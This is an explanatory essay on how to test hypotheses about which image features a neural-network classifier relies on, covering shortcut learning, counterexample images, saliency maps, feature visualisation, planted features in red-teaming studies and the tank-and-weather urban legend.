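# Testing hypotheses about what an image classifier relies on using counterexample images

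## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "boat", "car" or "cow". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it labels most of a large set of example photographs correctly, so developers don't write rules for recognising a boat, and nobody knows in advance which properties of a picture the classifier will respond to. People who study classifiers often propose hypotheses about this, for instance that a given classifier recognises boats by the water around them. Pictures can refute that hypothesis, for example if the classifier still labels a boat on a trailer in a car park "boat", or does not give that label to an empty lake.

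Which features a classifier relies on matters when it is used outside the laboratory. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

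### From pixels to scores

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Layers of simple units then transform these numbers. In the notation of Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a unit computes

$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

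where the $a_i$ are the numbers coming in, the $w_{ij}$ are weights, $b_j$ is a constant and $\rho$ is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer puts out one number per class. This is the classifier score for that class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, split such a network into a feature extractor, which condenses the pixels into a shorter description, and a head, which turns the description into scores. Neither part has a weight marked "water". Training lowers the error on the labelled pictures, and any property that helps to lower it will do.

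A classifier relies on a feature for a class if changing that feature alone changes the classifier's score for that class. A feature here is any property that an image can have or lack. For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier with ten classes, one of them "boat", is trained on 1,000 pictures of boats and 1,000 of other things, and water appears in 950 of the boat pictures and 50 of the others. Someone might propose that the classifier relies on water for the class "boat". A reliance hypothesis names the feature, the class and the range of images the claim is meant to cover.

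### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose the classifier responded only to water. It would correctly label 1,900 of the 2,000 training pictures, or 95%, as "boat" or "not boat". A classifier that responded only to hulls, and missed one hull in ten, would also get 1,900 right.

New test pictures don't help show which feature a classifier relies on if they come from the same distribution as the training pictures, with the same kinds of images in the same proportions. They usually do, because developers tend to split one collection at random into training and test sets. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve this task by using shape, the number of white pixels (moons have fewer),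 or position, among other possible rules. All three rules work equally well on new pictures made the same way. The network had learned to use position, and its performance fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

Position is a shortcut in that task, as water is for the boat classifier. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but does not make an image a member of that class. For example, a ship in dry dock is still a ship, even with no water around it. Judging whether a feature is a shortcut requires knowledge of the task. Whether a classifier relies on the feature is a separate question about the program. A classifier can rely on hulls, which are not a shortcut, and it can ignore a shortcut that is present in its training data.

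Lapuschkin and colleagues found a real case like the boat example when they compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of the image statistically. On boats, the network reached 77.2% average precision, a measure of how well a program ranks true boats above other pictures, and the Fisher vector classifier reached 70.9%. On horses they scored almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Heatmaps, which divide a score among the pixels, showed that the network's score for boats came mostly from the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's came mostly from water at the bottom of the image. When given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane". One shipwreck is weak evidence, because a wreck is an odd-looking boat in other ways too, but the precision figures alone gave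 no reason to check whether the classifier relied on water.

### Correlation, contribution, necessity, sufficiency

"It recognises boats by the water" can mean several things, and different pictures bear on each.

In the weakest sense, a classifier relies on water if water correlates with its predictions, meaning that it answers "boat" more often for pictures with water than for pictures without. A classifier that recognised every hull and ignored water would still meet this definition, because boats appear in 950 of the 1,000 training pictures with water and in only 50 of the 1,000 without.

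A stronger reading is that water contributes to the score, which is reliance as defined above. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the difference into a formula. Let $f$ be the score and let $C$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A correlation compares $E[f \mid C=1]$ with $E[f \mid C=0]$, the average scores of two different sets of pictures. The causal effect is

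$$E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

where $do$ means that somebody sets the feature and leaves the rest of the picture as it was. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so the effect of colour was zero. An explanation method that works from correlations, TCAV, nonetheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest there is.

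A classifier trained on photographs can ignore a feature that correlates with the label, or rely on one that doesn't. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained classifiers on 13 pairs of objects and gradually strengthened the correlation between the two objects in each pair. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the classifier lost little or no accuracy on a balanced mix of pictures in which the pairing no longer held, so it had mostly ignored a near-perfect correlation. Conversely, people appear in 54% of toothbrush pictures in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and in 54% of all its pictures, so there is no correlation to learn. Yet hiding the people changed the classifier's answer about the toothbrush at least 40% of the time.

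Two other claims concern the prediction itself. Water is necessary for the answer "boat" if removing it changes that answer, and sufficient if adding it changes another answer to "boat". *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) uses much the same definitions. A feature can contribute without being necessary or sufficient. If a sailing boat scores 0.9 for "boat" in front of the sea and 0.7 without it, and no other class comes close, then water contributes but the answer stays the same. The answer can also change because of what replaces the water. Tarmac, for example, may raise the score for "car" above the score for "boat". A tester should therefore record the scores as well as the prediction.

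In practice, necessity and sufficiency come in degrees. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity as the fraction of attempts in which changing only that feature changes the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure something close to sufficiency. They take images that lack the feature and that the classifier assigns to other classes, add the feature, and measure the fraction of predictions that switch to the suspected class. They treat the classifier as reliant on the feature if this fraction is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1.

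That measure would miss one kind of reliance. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 test models, each combining an object detector with a check for some attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. The model returns a low score whenever the object is missing, whatever the background. When the object is there, the model returns the detector's full score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it isn't. A boat classifier built this way would rely on water, but testing it on images of lakes without boats wouldn't reveal that.

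### Four kinds of image

A picture can contain only a boat, only water, both, or neither. The two columns below show the answers the classifier would give under two rival hypotheses, both of which fit the pictures people usually look at.

| Image | Example | Training pictures | Answer if only water counts | Answer if only the hull counts | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat with water | Yacht in a harbour | 950 | boat | boat | None by itself |
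| Boat without water | Boat on a trailer | 50 | not boat | boat | Water is necessary |
| Water without boat | Empty lake | 50 | boat | not boat | Water is sufficient |
| Neither | Car in a street | 950 | not boat | not boat | None by itself |

Nearly all the training pictures of boats also show water, and for these the two hypotheses make the same prediction. A thousand more correctly labelled harbour scenes would not favour either hypothesis. The same is true of pictures of cars in the street. The predictions differ only for the two sparse rows, which hold 100 of the 2,000 pictures.

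Images from the well-filled rows are still useful because they can be edited. Removing the water from a harbour scene leaves a boat without water, and if nothing else has changed, the difference between the classifier's scores for the two images is the water's contribution in that scene. Adding water to the street scene measures its contribution when no boat is present. The two contributions can differ, as they do in the models that Li and colleagues built.

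Plumb and colleagues sorted COCO in this way for tennis rackets and people. Of the training pictures with a racket, 99% also contain a person. The classifier's accuracy was 86.6% on rackets with people and 41.2% on rackets without. Hiding the people in pictures with both changed the classifier's answer 63% of the time, so a person is often necessary for it to detect a racket. A person is almost never sufficient, since the classifier was right on 99.5% of pictures with people and no racket, only half a point below its accuracy on pictures with neither. Yet pictures with people and no racket are so common in COCO that they still produced roughly 40% of all the classifier's errors.

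Pictures with water and no boat usually contain something else that supports a different class. *Spurious ImageNet*, a set of test pictures from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), shows features without the class they go with, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. In one case, the feeder led the classifier to predict "hummingbird" over "bee", with no hummingbird in the picture. An error like this is evidence that the classifier relies on the feature, but a correct answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If the classifier answers "cow" for a cow standing in the sea, water may still have raised the boat score, but not enough to change the prediction.

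Which feature a classifier follows when two conflict is a different question from how much its recognition depends on each. A long-running dispute about texture is partly about this difference. Earlier experiments combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, and networks trained on the ImageNet collection often classified the images by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 28% when they broke up local shape, so they concluded that it relied mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a fall in accuracy reflects both reliance on the feature and the amount of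 damage the edit does. When they compared edits that did similar damage, losing texture did more harm than losing shape to all five convolutional networks they tested. The question remains open because they measured damage with handcrafted image statistics and also used a different edit to disrupt shape. Their objection still applies to testing whether a classifier relies on water to recognise boats. Greying out the lower half of a harbour scene removes more than the water, so a control edit of the same size that leaves the water intact is needed to separate the effect of losing the water from that of the other damage.

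### Counterexamples and their neighbours

A candidate counterexample is an image for which the hypothesis makes a prediction that could turn out false. If the prediction is false, the image is a counterexample. Which images qualify depends on the hypothesis. A boat on a trailer is a candidate counterexample to the hypothesis that water is necessary for the label "boat", and it becomes a counterexample if the classifier labels it "boat". A counterexample can therefore be an image that the classifier gets right. An empty lake is a counterexample to the hypothesis that water is sufficient if the classifier labels it anything other than "boat". Neither image refutes the hypothesis that water contributes to the boat score. Refuting that requires two images of the same boat, one with water and one without, that get the same boat score.

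An adversarial example, by contrast, is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make the classifier err. If a faint pattern of noise changes the answer for a harbour scene from "boat" to "cow", the classifier has a weakness, but the water is still in the image, and the change doesn't show whether the water contributed to the answer "boat". The example refutes only the claim that water is sufficient in every possible image, including altered ones. Hardly anyone means that, which is one reason to state the range of images a claim covers.

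Some writers also use "counterexample" loosely for any counterfactual image, a version of an image changed as little as possible. Plumb and colleagues make such images by changing a named feature, for instance by hiding the people, and then check how the classifier responds. The methods that Delzer and Bender describe instead search for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and a person then looks at what changed. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), images altered so that the classifier would label them "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up in photos, gained human fingers, and those altered towards "granny smith" gained text like that of a watermark. Such images are useful for suggesting hypotheses. A counterfactual image is a counterexample only if a hypothesis predicted beforehand what the classifier would do with it and the classifier did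 something else. If a harbour scene's boat score drops when the water is removed, the image agrees with the water hypothesis and so is not a counterexample to it.

### One image or the whole class

The claim that water raised the score of one photograph needs different evidence from the claim that the classifier relies on water to recognize boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a Fisher vector classifier and a set of horse pictures, about a fifth of which had a source tag in a corner. The classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out weakened the answer "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". But the researchers found that the classifier also used other strategies, including one based on the horse and rider and another based on wooden hurdles. Somebody who examined only one untagged horse picture would have found nothing wrong. Delzer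 and Bender make the same point about heatmaps in general, that the explanation of one picture can look sound simply because the shortcut isn't in that picture.

Averaging over many pictures, as Goyal and colleagues do, supports a claim about the class but can hide differences between pictures. If removing the water lowers the boat score in half the pictures and raises it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero, although the classifier relies on water in every picture. Anyone making a claim about a class should therefore state whether it concerns every image in its range, most of them or the average. A single photograph of a boat on a trailer can refute "water is always necessary" if the classifier still recognizes the boat, but refuting "water is usually necessary" requires counting such cases across many photographs, and even a large count covers only a finite part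 of an unlimited range.

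## Where hypotheses about a classifier come from

Knowing the training data can be enough to suspect that a boat classifier relies on water, since anyone who looked through the boat photographs would notice how many of them show water. More often, people get hypotheses from the classifier's scores and errors, heatmaps of influential pixels, the photographs that most strongly activate one of its internal units, or synthetic images made to activate a unit. Agents built on language models now also propose hypotheses. Each of these sources gives incomplete information, and several experiments have measured how often they lead people to the right hypothesis.

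### Scores and errors

The easiest source of hypotheses is the classifier's own output. A tester runs the classifier on a collection of pictures, sorts them by their score for one class, and looks at both ends of the list and at the mistakes. If the boat classifier responded only to water, its mistakes would be boats on land and lakes without boats, and most people who looked through them would soon think of water. But sorting shows only what correlates with the score. The pictures with the highest boat scores would probably also share a horizon, open sky and a lot of blue, any of which could be raising the score. And if the collection contained no boats on land, the most informative mistakes would be missing.

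Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues compared sorted outputs with two more elaborate methods in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated images of two kinds of imaginary animal built from blocks. The two kinds differ in the position of their legs, and the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the kind of animal. The network they trained relied mostly on the legs, but also on colour and shape. One group of participants saw 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's score. Another group saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changes as its score rises or falls. A third group saw "concepts", sets of images with highlighted regions that a program had extracted from the network's internal activity. All participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

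People with the sorted grid gave 80.8% correct answers and those with counterfactual images 84.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those with concepts gave 32.2%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Counterfactual images helped more people notice colour (82% against 59% for the grid), but they also altered the background very slightly, and more people wrongly named the background as relevant. Many participants who missed the colour reasoned that it couldn't matter if both kinds of animal appeared in blue, but a classifier can rely on a feature that doesn't decide the answer by itself.

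Whether it is wrong to say that the network relied on the background also depends on how reliance is defined. When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the score moved by a median of 0.52, almost as much as the 0.58 for block shape. If any change in the score counts as reliance, the network relied on both. But changing the background raised or lowered the score unpredictably, while changing the shape moved it more consistently in one direction. A hypothesis drawn from sorted outputs should therefore name a direction ("water raises the boat score") as well as a feature.

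### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or heatmap, marks each pixel by its influence on the score. The simplest version is the gradient

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the picture, $S$ is the score for a class, and $E(x)$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods cover parts of the picture and record what happens to the score. If the lower half of a harbour scene lights up, a person will think of water.

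A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, but it doesn't show which property of those parts matters. If the map highlights the lower half of a boat photo, the classifier may be relying on the water, the colour blue, the texture of the ripples or the reflection of the hull. Features that overlap in the image, such as an object's colour and shape, produce highlights on the same pixels. A feature of the whole image, such as blur, has no particular location for the map to highlight.

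The best-known demonstration that heatmaps help is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method that varies the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the other two labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw the same pictures with the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

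This is decent evidence that an explanation can bring the right hypothesis to mind. It's weaker evidence about how much the explanation adds, because the same students answered twice and the researchers describe no comparison group that simply took a second look. The case was also an easy one. Snow has a name and a place in the picture, and almost half the students had thought of it from the predictions alone. (Errors don't always do so well. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a study of text classifiers in which people looked at many mistakes without noticing serious problems in the data.)

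A heatmap can also look convincing when it depends little on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change in both cases.

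Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back to the pixels, stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier. With integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken such a map for a real explanation.

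Later work has confirmed part of this and disputed part. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random one, passing the modified check as well as the plain gradient did. When an image contains a single object, a map of its edges may look right for any network, so a failure is hard to interpret. Researchers still run the original check on new designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network. A person who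 looks at the map may still not think of the right feature.

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods on classifiers that relied on a planted hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and on classifiers that relied on none of these. They scored heatmaps of tagged pictures by their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted would have suspected the classifier of relying on it in both cases. For the blurred background, none of the heatmap methods worked reliably.

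They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants weren't warned about it, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. When participants were warned about possible shortcuts, the median was still 3 for those who saw heatmaps. It fell to 2 only for those who saw results from TCAV, a method that scores a concept such as "tag". Somebody has to name the concept before TCAV can score it, so TCAV is of little use for thinking of new concepts.

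*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It proposes a measure that applies to all types of explanation, and according to its subtitle, some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Even if they are, a tester would still have to name the feature that a revealing map highlights.

### Images that excite a unit

A tester can also examine what a single unit of the network responds to, rather than which pixels matter in one picture. One way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. For the output unit of the class "boat", these are the photographs with the highest "boat" scores, and they too show only which features correlate with a high score.

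Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this. A program creates a synthetic image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's activation. An activation atlas arranges many such images on one map. In principle, the synthetic image contains only what the unit responds to, so a unit that responds to dogs' eyes should yield eyes without the rest of the face. But the program needs extra constraints to produce a legible image, and these may affect what appears in it. An image that maximises the activation also reveals little about how the unit responds to ordinary pictures.

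In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use such images to predict the effect of an intervention. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit in a network trained on ImageNet and made two versions of each, covering a square where it lowered the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the version that activated the unit more. Fifty people recruited online worked with each type of reference image.

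With feature visualisations, participants chose correctly 68% of the time (67% in the detailed results), compared with 60% for people without any reference images and the 50% expected from guessing. Two simple rules each reached 63%: choosing the version that leaves the main object uncovered, and choosing the version whose square hides the more uniform area. With other references, such as the photographs that excite the unit most, people scored 66% to 67%, statistically indistinguishable from the result with feature visualisations. Two of the researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the small gain.

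In an earlier laboratory experiment, some of the same researchers asked people which of two different photographs excited a unit more. Example photographs helped people answer more than synthetic images did. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that experiment online with some of the same units and got the same result. Their own experiment covers only one older network and squares of one size, and people did much better on some units than on others. It also asked people about units inside the network, which is quite different from asking them to name a shortcut for a class.

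### Recovering planted features

The husky study planted one obvious shortcut. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve features in an ImageNet network by altering or relabelling a small share of its training pictures. Four were small patches, such as a smiley, four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. After training, the network labelled pictures containing a fork as "cicada" about 31% of the time.

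A thousand people then tried to identify the planted features from synthetic images. Each saw the output of one of nine methods, or of all nine together, and chose among eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the styles. People who saw the output of all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Images made for the output unit of the affected class helped more than images made for the internal units most strongly connected with it.

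Casper and colleagues gave saliency maps an easier task, applying 16 methods to pictures that already contained a planted patch and measuring how closely each map matched the patch's position. Most struggled to beat an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture in turn and records the change in score, beat it consistently. A saliency map also needs a picture that contains the feature, and someone who doesn't suspect that the classifier relies on forks may not have a picture of one. Synthesis methods don't need such a picture, which is the main reason to use them despite their modest results.

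Both this experiment and the one by Sixt and colleagues probably make the tools look better than they are in practice, because participants chose from a list that included the right answer, which a tester with a new boat classifier wouldn't have. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted features as strong associations, so these may be much easier to find than real faults. On the other hand, these participants spent only a few minutes on a survey, while a tester can go back and examine the classifier again.

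### Features without a name

All these methods end with a person naming what they see. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, give a reason to doubt that this is always possible. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. In each image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the classifier's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, remained.

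One of their networks labelled 95.2% of the full test pictures correctly and 94.8% of these remnants, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. When the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Four people shown 100 of the selected remnants got 19.2% right on average, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. They found it in ImageNet classifiers too, although in some of those cases the sufficient pixels are easy to describe. For one picture labelled "pizza", they lay mostly on the edge of the plate and on the table.

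New networks trained only on remnants classified the remnants of unseen pictures about as well as ordinary networks classify full pictures, so the remnants aren't just noise that happens to fool one network. But this doesn't establish what a network relies on in a full picture. The researchers used a network's own confidence to choose the pixels, so the choice itself may carry information about the answer, and a few dots on a blank background are unlike anything in the original training data. The result shows only that these pixels are sufficient when everything else is masked. Which pixels are sufficient also varies between networks, since a second network with the same design, trained separately on the same pictures, labelled only 25.8% of the first one's remnants correctly.

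Even with these reservations, the experiment gives testers a reason to doubt that their list of hypotheses includes the true feature. Suppose a tester lists water, hull, sky and horizon as possible features for the class "boat", and evidence rules out all but water. That supports water only if the true feature was on the list. The classifier might instead respond to a fine pattern of light and dark that ripples usually produce. Removing the water from a picture would also remove the pattern, so the water hypothesis would appear to pass. Only a picture of a boat on a perfectly still lake would distinguish the two. Carter and colleagues warn against explanation methods that favour results people find sensible. If a classifier does rely on patterns that look meaningless, an accurate explanation of it should look meaningless too, and a sensible-looking explanation will be misleading.

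### Weak evidence, useful guesses

All these tools can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, because how somebody came to think of a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true. A heatmap may be poor evidence that a classifier relies on water but still a good reason to test for it, since a sound test doesn't depend on the heatmap being right. In the husky study, for example, the explanations more than doubled the number of students who thought of snow. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise using a heatmap to check a visible feature that the tester already suspects, on pictures that contain it. But their heatmaps often marked a tag that the classifier ignored, so even a positive check should lead to a test with altered pictures rather than replace one.

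The defence fails if nobody tests the hypothesis, or if they test it on the same pictures that suggested it. Ten harbour scenes with a bright lower half may suggest that the classifier relies on water, but counting those scenes again as support adds no new evidence.

A source of hypotheses also has to be right reasonably often, even when every hypothesis is tested. Suppose a test passes 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. If 20 of 100 hypotheses are true, on average 18 true and 8 false ones will pass, so about 69% of those that pass are true. If only 2 of the 100 are true, on average 1.8 true and 9.8 false ones will pass, so only about 16% of those that pass are true. A worse source therefore calls for a stricter test. It also takes more time per discovery, so a feature visualisation that takes an afternoon to produce has to suggest something that quicker alternatives, such as the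 sorted outputs, would not.

Finally, at least one source has to suggest the true hypothesis, because testing can eliminate wrong guesses but can't supply the right one. In these experiments, none of the methods found certain features, such as the planted styles. Using several sources helps if they miss different features. One of the methods that Casper and colleagues introduced combines two sources. It first synthesises patches that push the classifier towards a chosen class, then looks for patches of real photographs that produce similar activity inside the network, pastes 300 of these into other pictures, and keeps the ten that raise the score for that class most. In one case, the remaining patches showed cats, and they made the classifier label envelopes as cartons. Pasting tests those particular patches, but it's still a guess that what they have in common is "cat" rather than "fur"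 or "pointed ears", and testing that guess takes new pictures.

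## Accepting a hypothesis untested, and stating it so that it can fail

People can accept a hypothesis about a network on very different grounds. Suppose someone makes a feature visualisation of one neuron, and the image looks like dogs. They could conclude straight away that the neuron detects dogs. They could first run photographs through the network and check whether the neuron responds to the ones of dogs. They could remove the neuron, by fixing its output at zero, and see whether the network gets worse at recognising dogs. Or they could name a rival hypothesis, for example that the neuron detects fur, and compare how much worse the network gets at recognising dogs and cats when the neuron is removed, using a test with known error rates.

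Each step gives stronger grounds for accepting the hypothesis. The visualisation shows only a resemblance. The photographs could in principle refute the hypothesis, but a response to dogs doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to fur, snouts or something harder to describe. Removing the neuron is a stricter test, because if the network still recognises dogs just as well, it didn't need the neuron. The comparison with cats also helps test whether "dog" describes the neuron better than "fur".

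Such attempts sometimes refute a convincing hypothesis. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a neuron in a text-predicting network whose activity followed the sentiment of the text. Other researchers later removed this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, so it hardly depended on the neuron.

Critics often complain that interpretability research, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, treats hypotheses as conclusions. Somebody who stops at the visualisation does this, accepting a hypothesis untested because a picture looks right. To count as tested, the hypothesis must have survived a test it could have failed. Further images that agree with the hypothesis don't always provide such a test. Images of boats on trailers would test the hypothesis that the boat classifier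 needs water, but more harbour scenes would not.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that confirming instances of a theory mean very little unless somebody has tried and failed to refute it. Morcos and Leavitt begin their paper with his warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want". With image classifiers, it is easy to be uncritical because images that seem to confirm a hypothesis are so plentiful.

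### The network that learned the weather

For more than thirty years, teachers and writers have told a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to find tanks among trees. The network correctly sorted both its training pictures and the pictures that the researchers had held back from the same collection, but it did no better than chance on new ones. Then someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

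This probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traces versions of the story back to the early 1990s without finding an original source. The versions disagree about what the network detected. In some, the tanks appear on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones. In others, the network responded to the angle of the shadows, or to a difference in how someone had developed two rolls of film. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, depending on the version. Writers who give a source usually cite a recent retelling, such as one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992 in nearly the same words, once in an article that introduced it as a "legend" and once in a book that left that word out.

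Researchers really did work on recognising tanks in the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it at Philco-Ford, later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither he nor the paper he published with a colleague in 1964 mentions a failure. The researchers also removed absolute brightness from the photographs during processing, so Branwen doubts the system could have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

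The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled hearing a talk some fifty years earlier about a network that detected tanks. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked. Branwen suggests that the talk was about Kanal's project and that, as listeners repeated the remark, they came to describe a possible flaw as an actual one. The mistake would have been hard to correct because the reports were classified. This reconstruction fits the known facts, but it is also an unconfirmed hypothesis, and failing to find a source doesn't prove that no such network existed.

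Even if the events did happen, most versions of the story accept an explanation without testing it. Someone notices the difference in weather and takes it to be the reason the network failed on the new pictures. But the two collections of pictures could have differed in many other ways, such as the season, the camera or the positions of the tanks, and any of these might explain the failure. The researchers could easily have tested the explanation by brightening and darkening the original pictures, or by photographing the same woods with and without tanks in both kinds of weather. If the network's answers had changed with the tanks rather than the light, they would have refuted the explanation.

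The same thing has begun to happen to the husky study. Branwen quotes a 2017 article that describes the classifier as accidentally learning to recognise snow, although the researchers deliberately trained it to do so.

Branwen recommends using real cases instead, though some have been tested better than others. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, described a project in which students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so each class had its own pattern of bubbles. The classifier did surprisingly well, and a saliency map then indicated that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. This is a likely explanation, but a picture of the bubbles without an insect would have tested it better. A 2019 study of a commercial skin cancer classifier compared photographs of lesions before and after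 they were marked with purple ink, and found that the ink raised the predicted probability of cancer. The probability could have stayed the same, so the comparison tested whether the classifier relied on the ink. It doesn't settle whether that reliance is harmful, because doctors mark the lesions that worry them, so the ink may carry useful information.

### Making a vague claim precise

A hypothesis must be precise to be testable. Morcos and Leavitt think the lack of falsifiable hypotheses is the main obstacle to progress in interpretability. They also blame the appeal of striking pictures, reliance on unchecked methods, too little measurement, and too few experiments on whether explanations help people. As part of their evidence, they note that some saliency maps fail randomisation checks. They argue that researchers too often assume that a method reflects the network and that a few examples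 represent its general behaviour.

Their illustration of how intuition misleads comes from the bell curve. In one dimension, most values lie near the middle, but this stops being true in many dimensions. Suppose a program draws each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour picture from a bell curve with mean 0, standing for medium grey, and standard deviation 1. The single most probable picture is plain grey, at distance 0 from the centre. Yet practically every picture the program produces looks like static and lies at a distance of about

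$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

from the centre. This matters for feature visualisation. If a neuron responds to static, a program that searches for its "optimal" picture may produce a grey square, which looks nothing like the pictures that excite the neuron.

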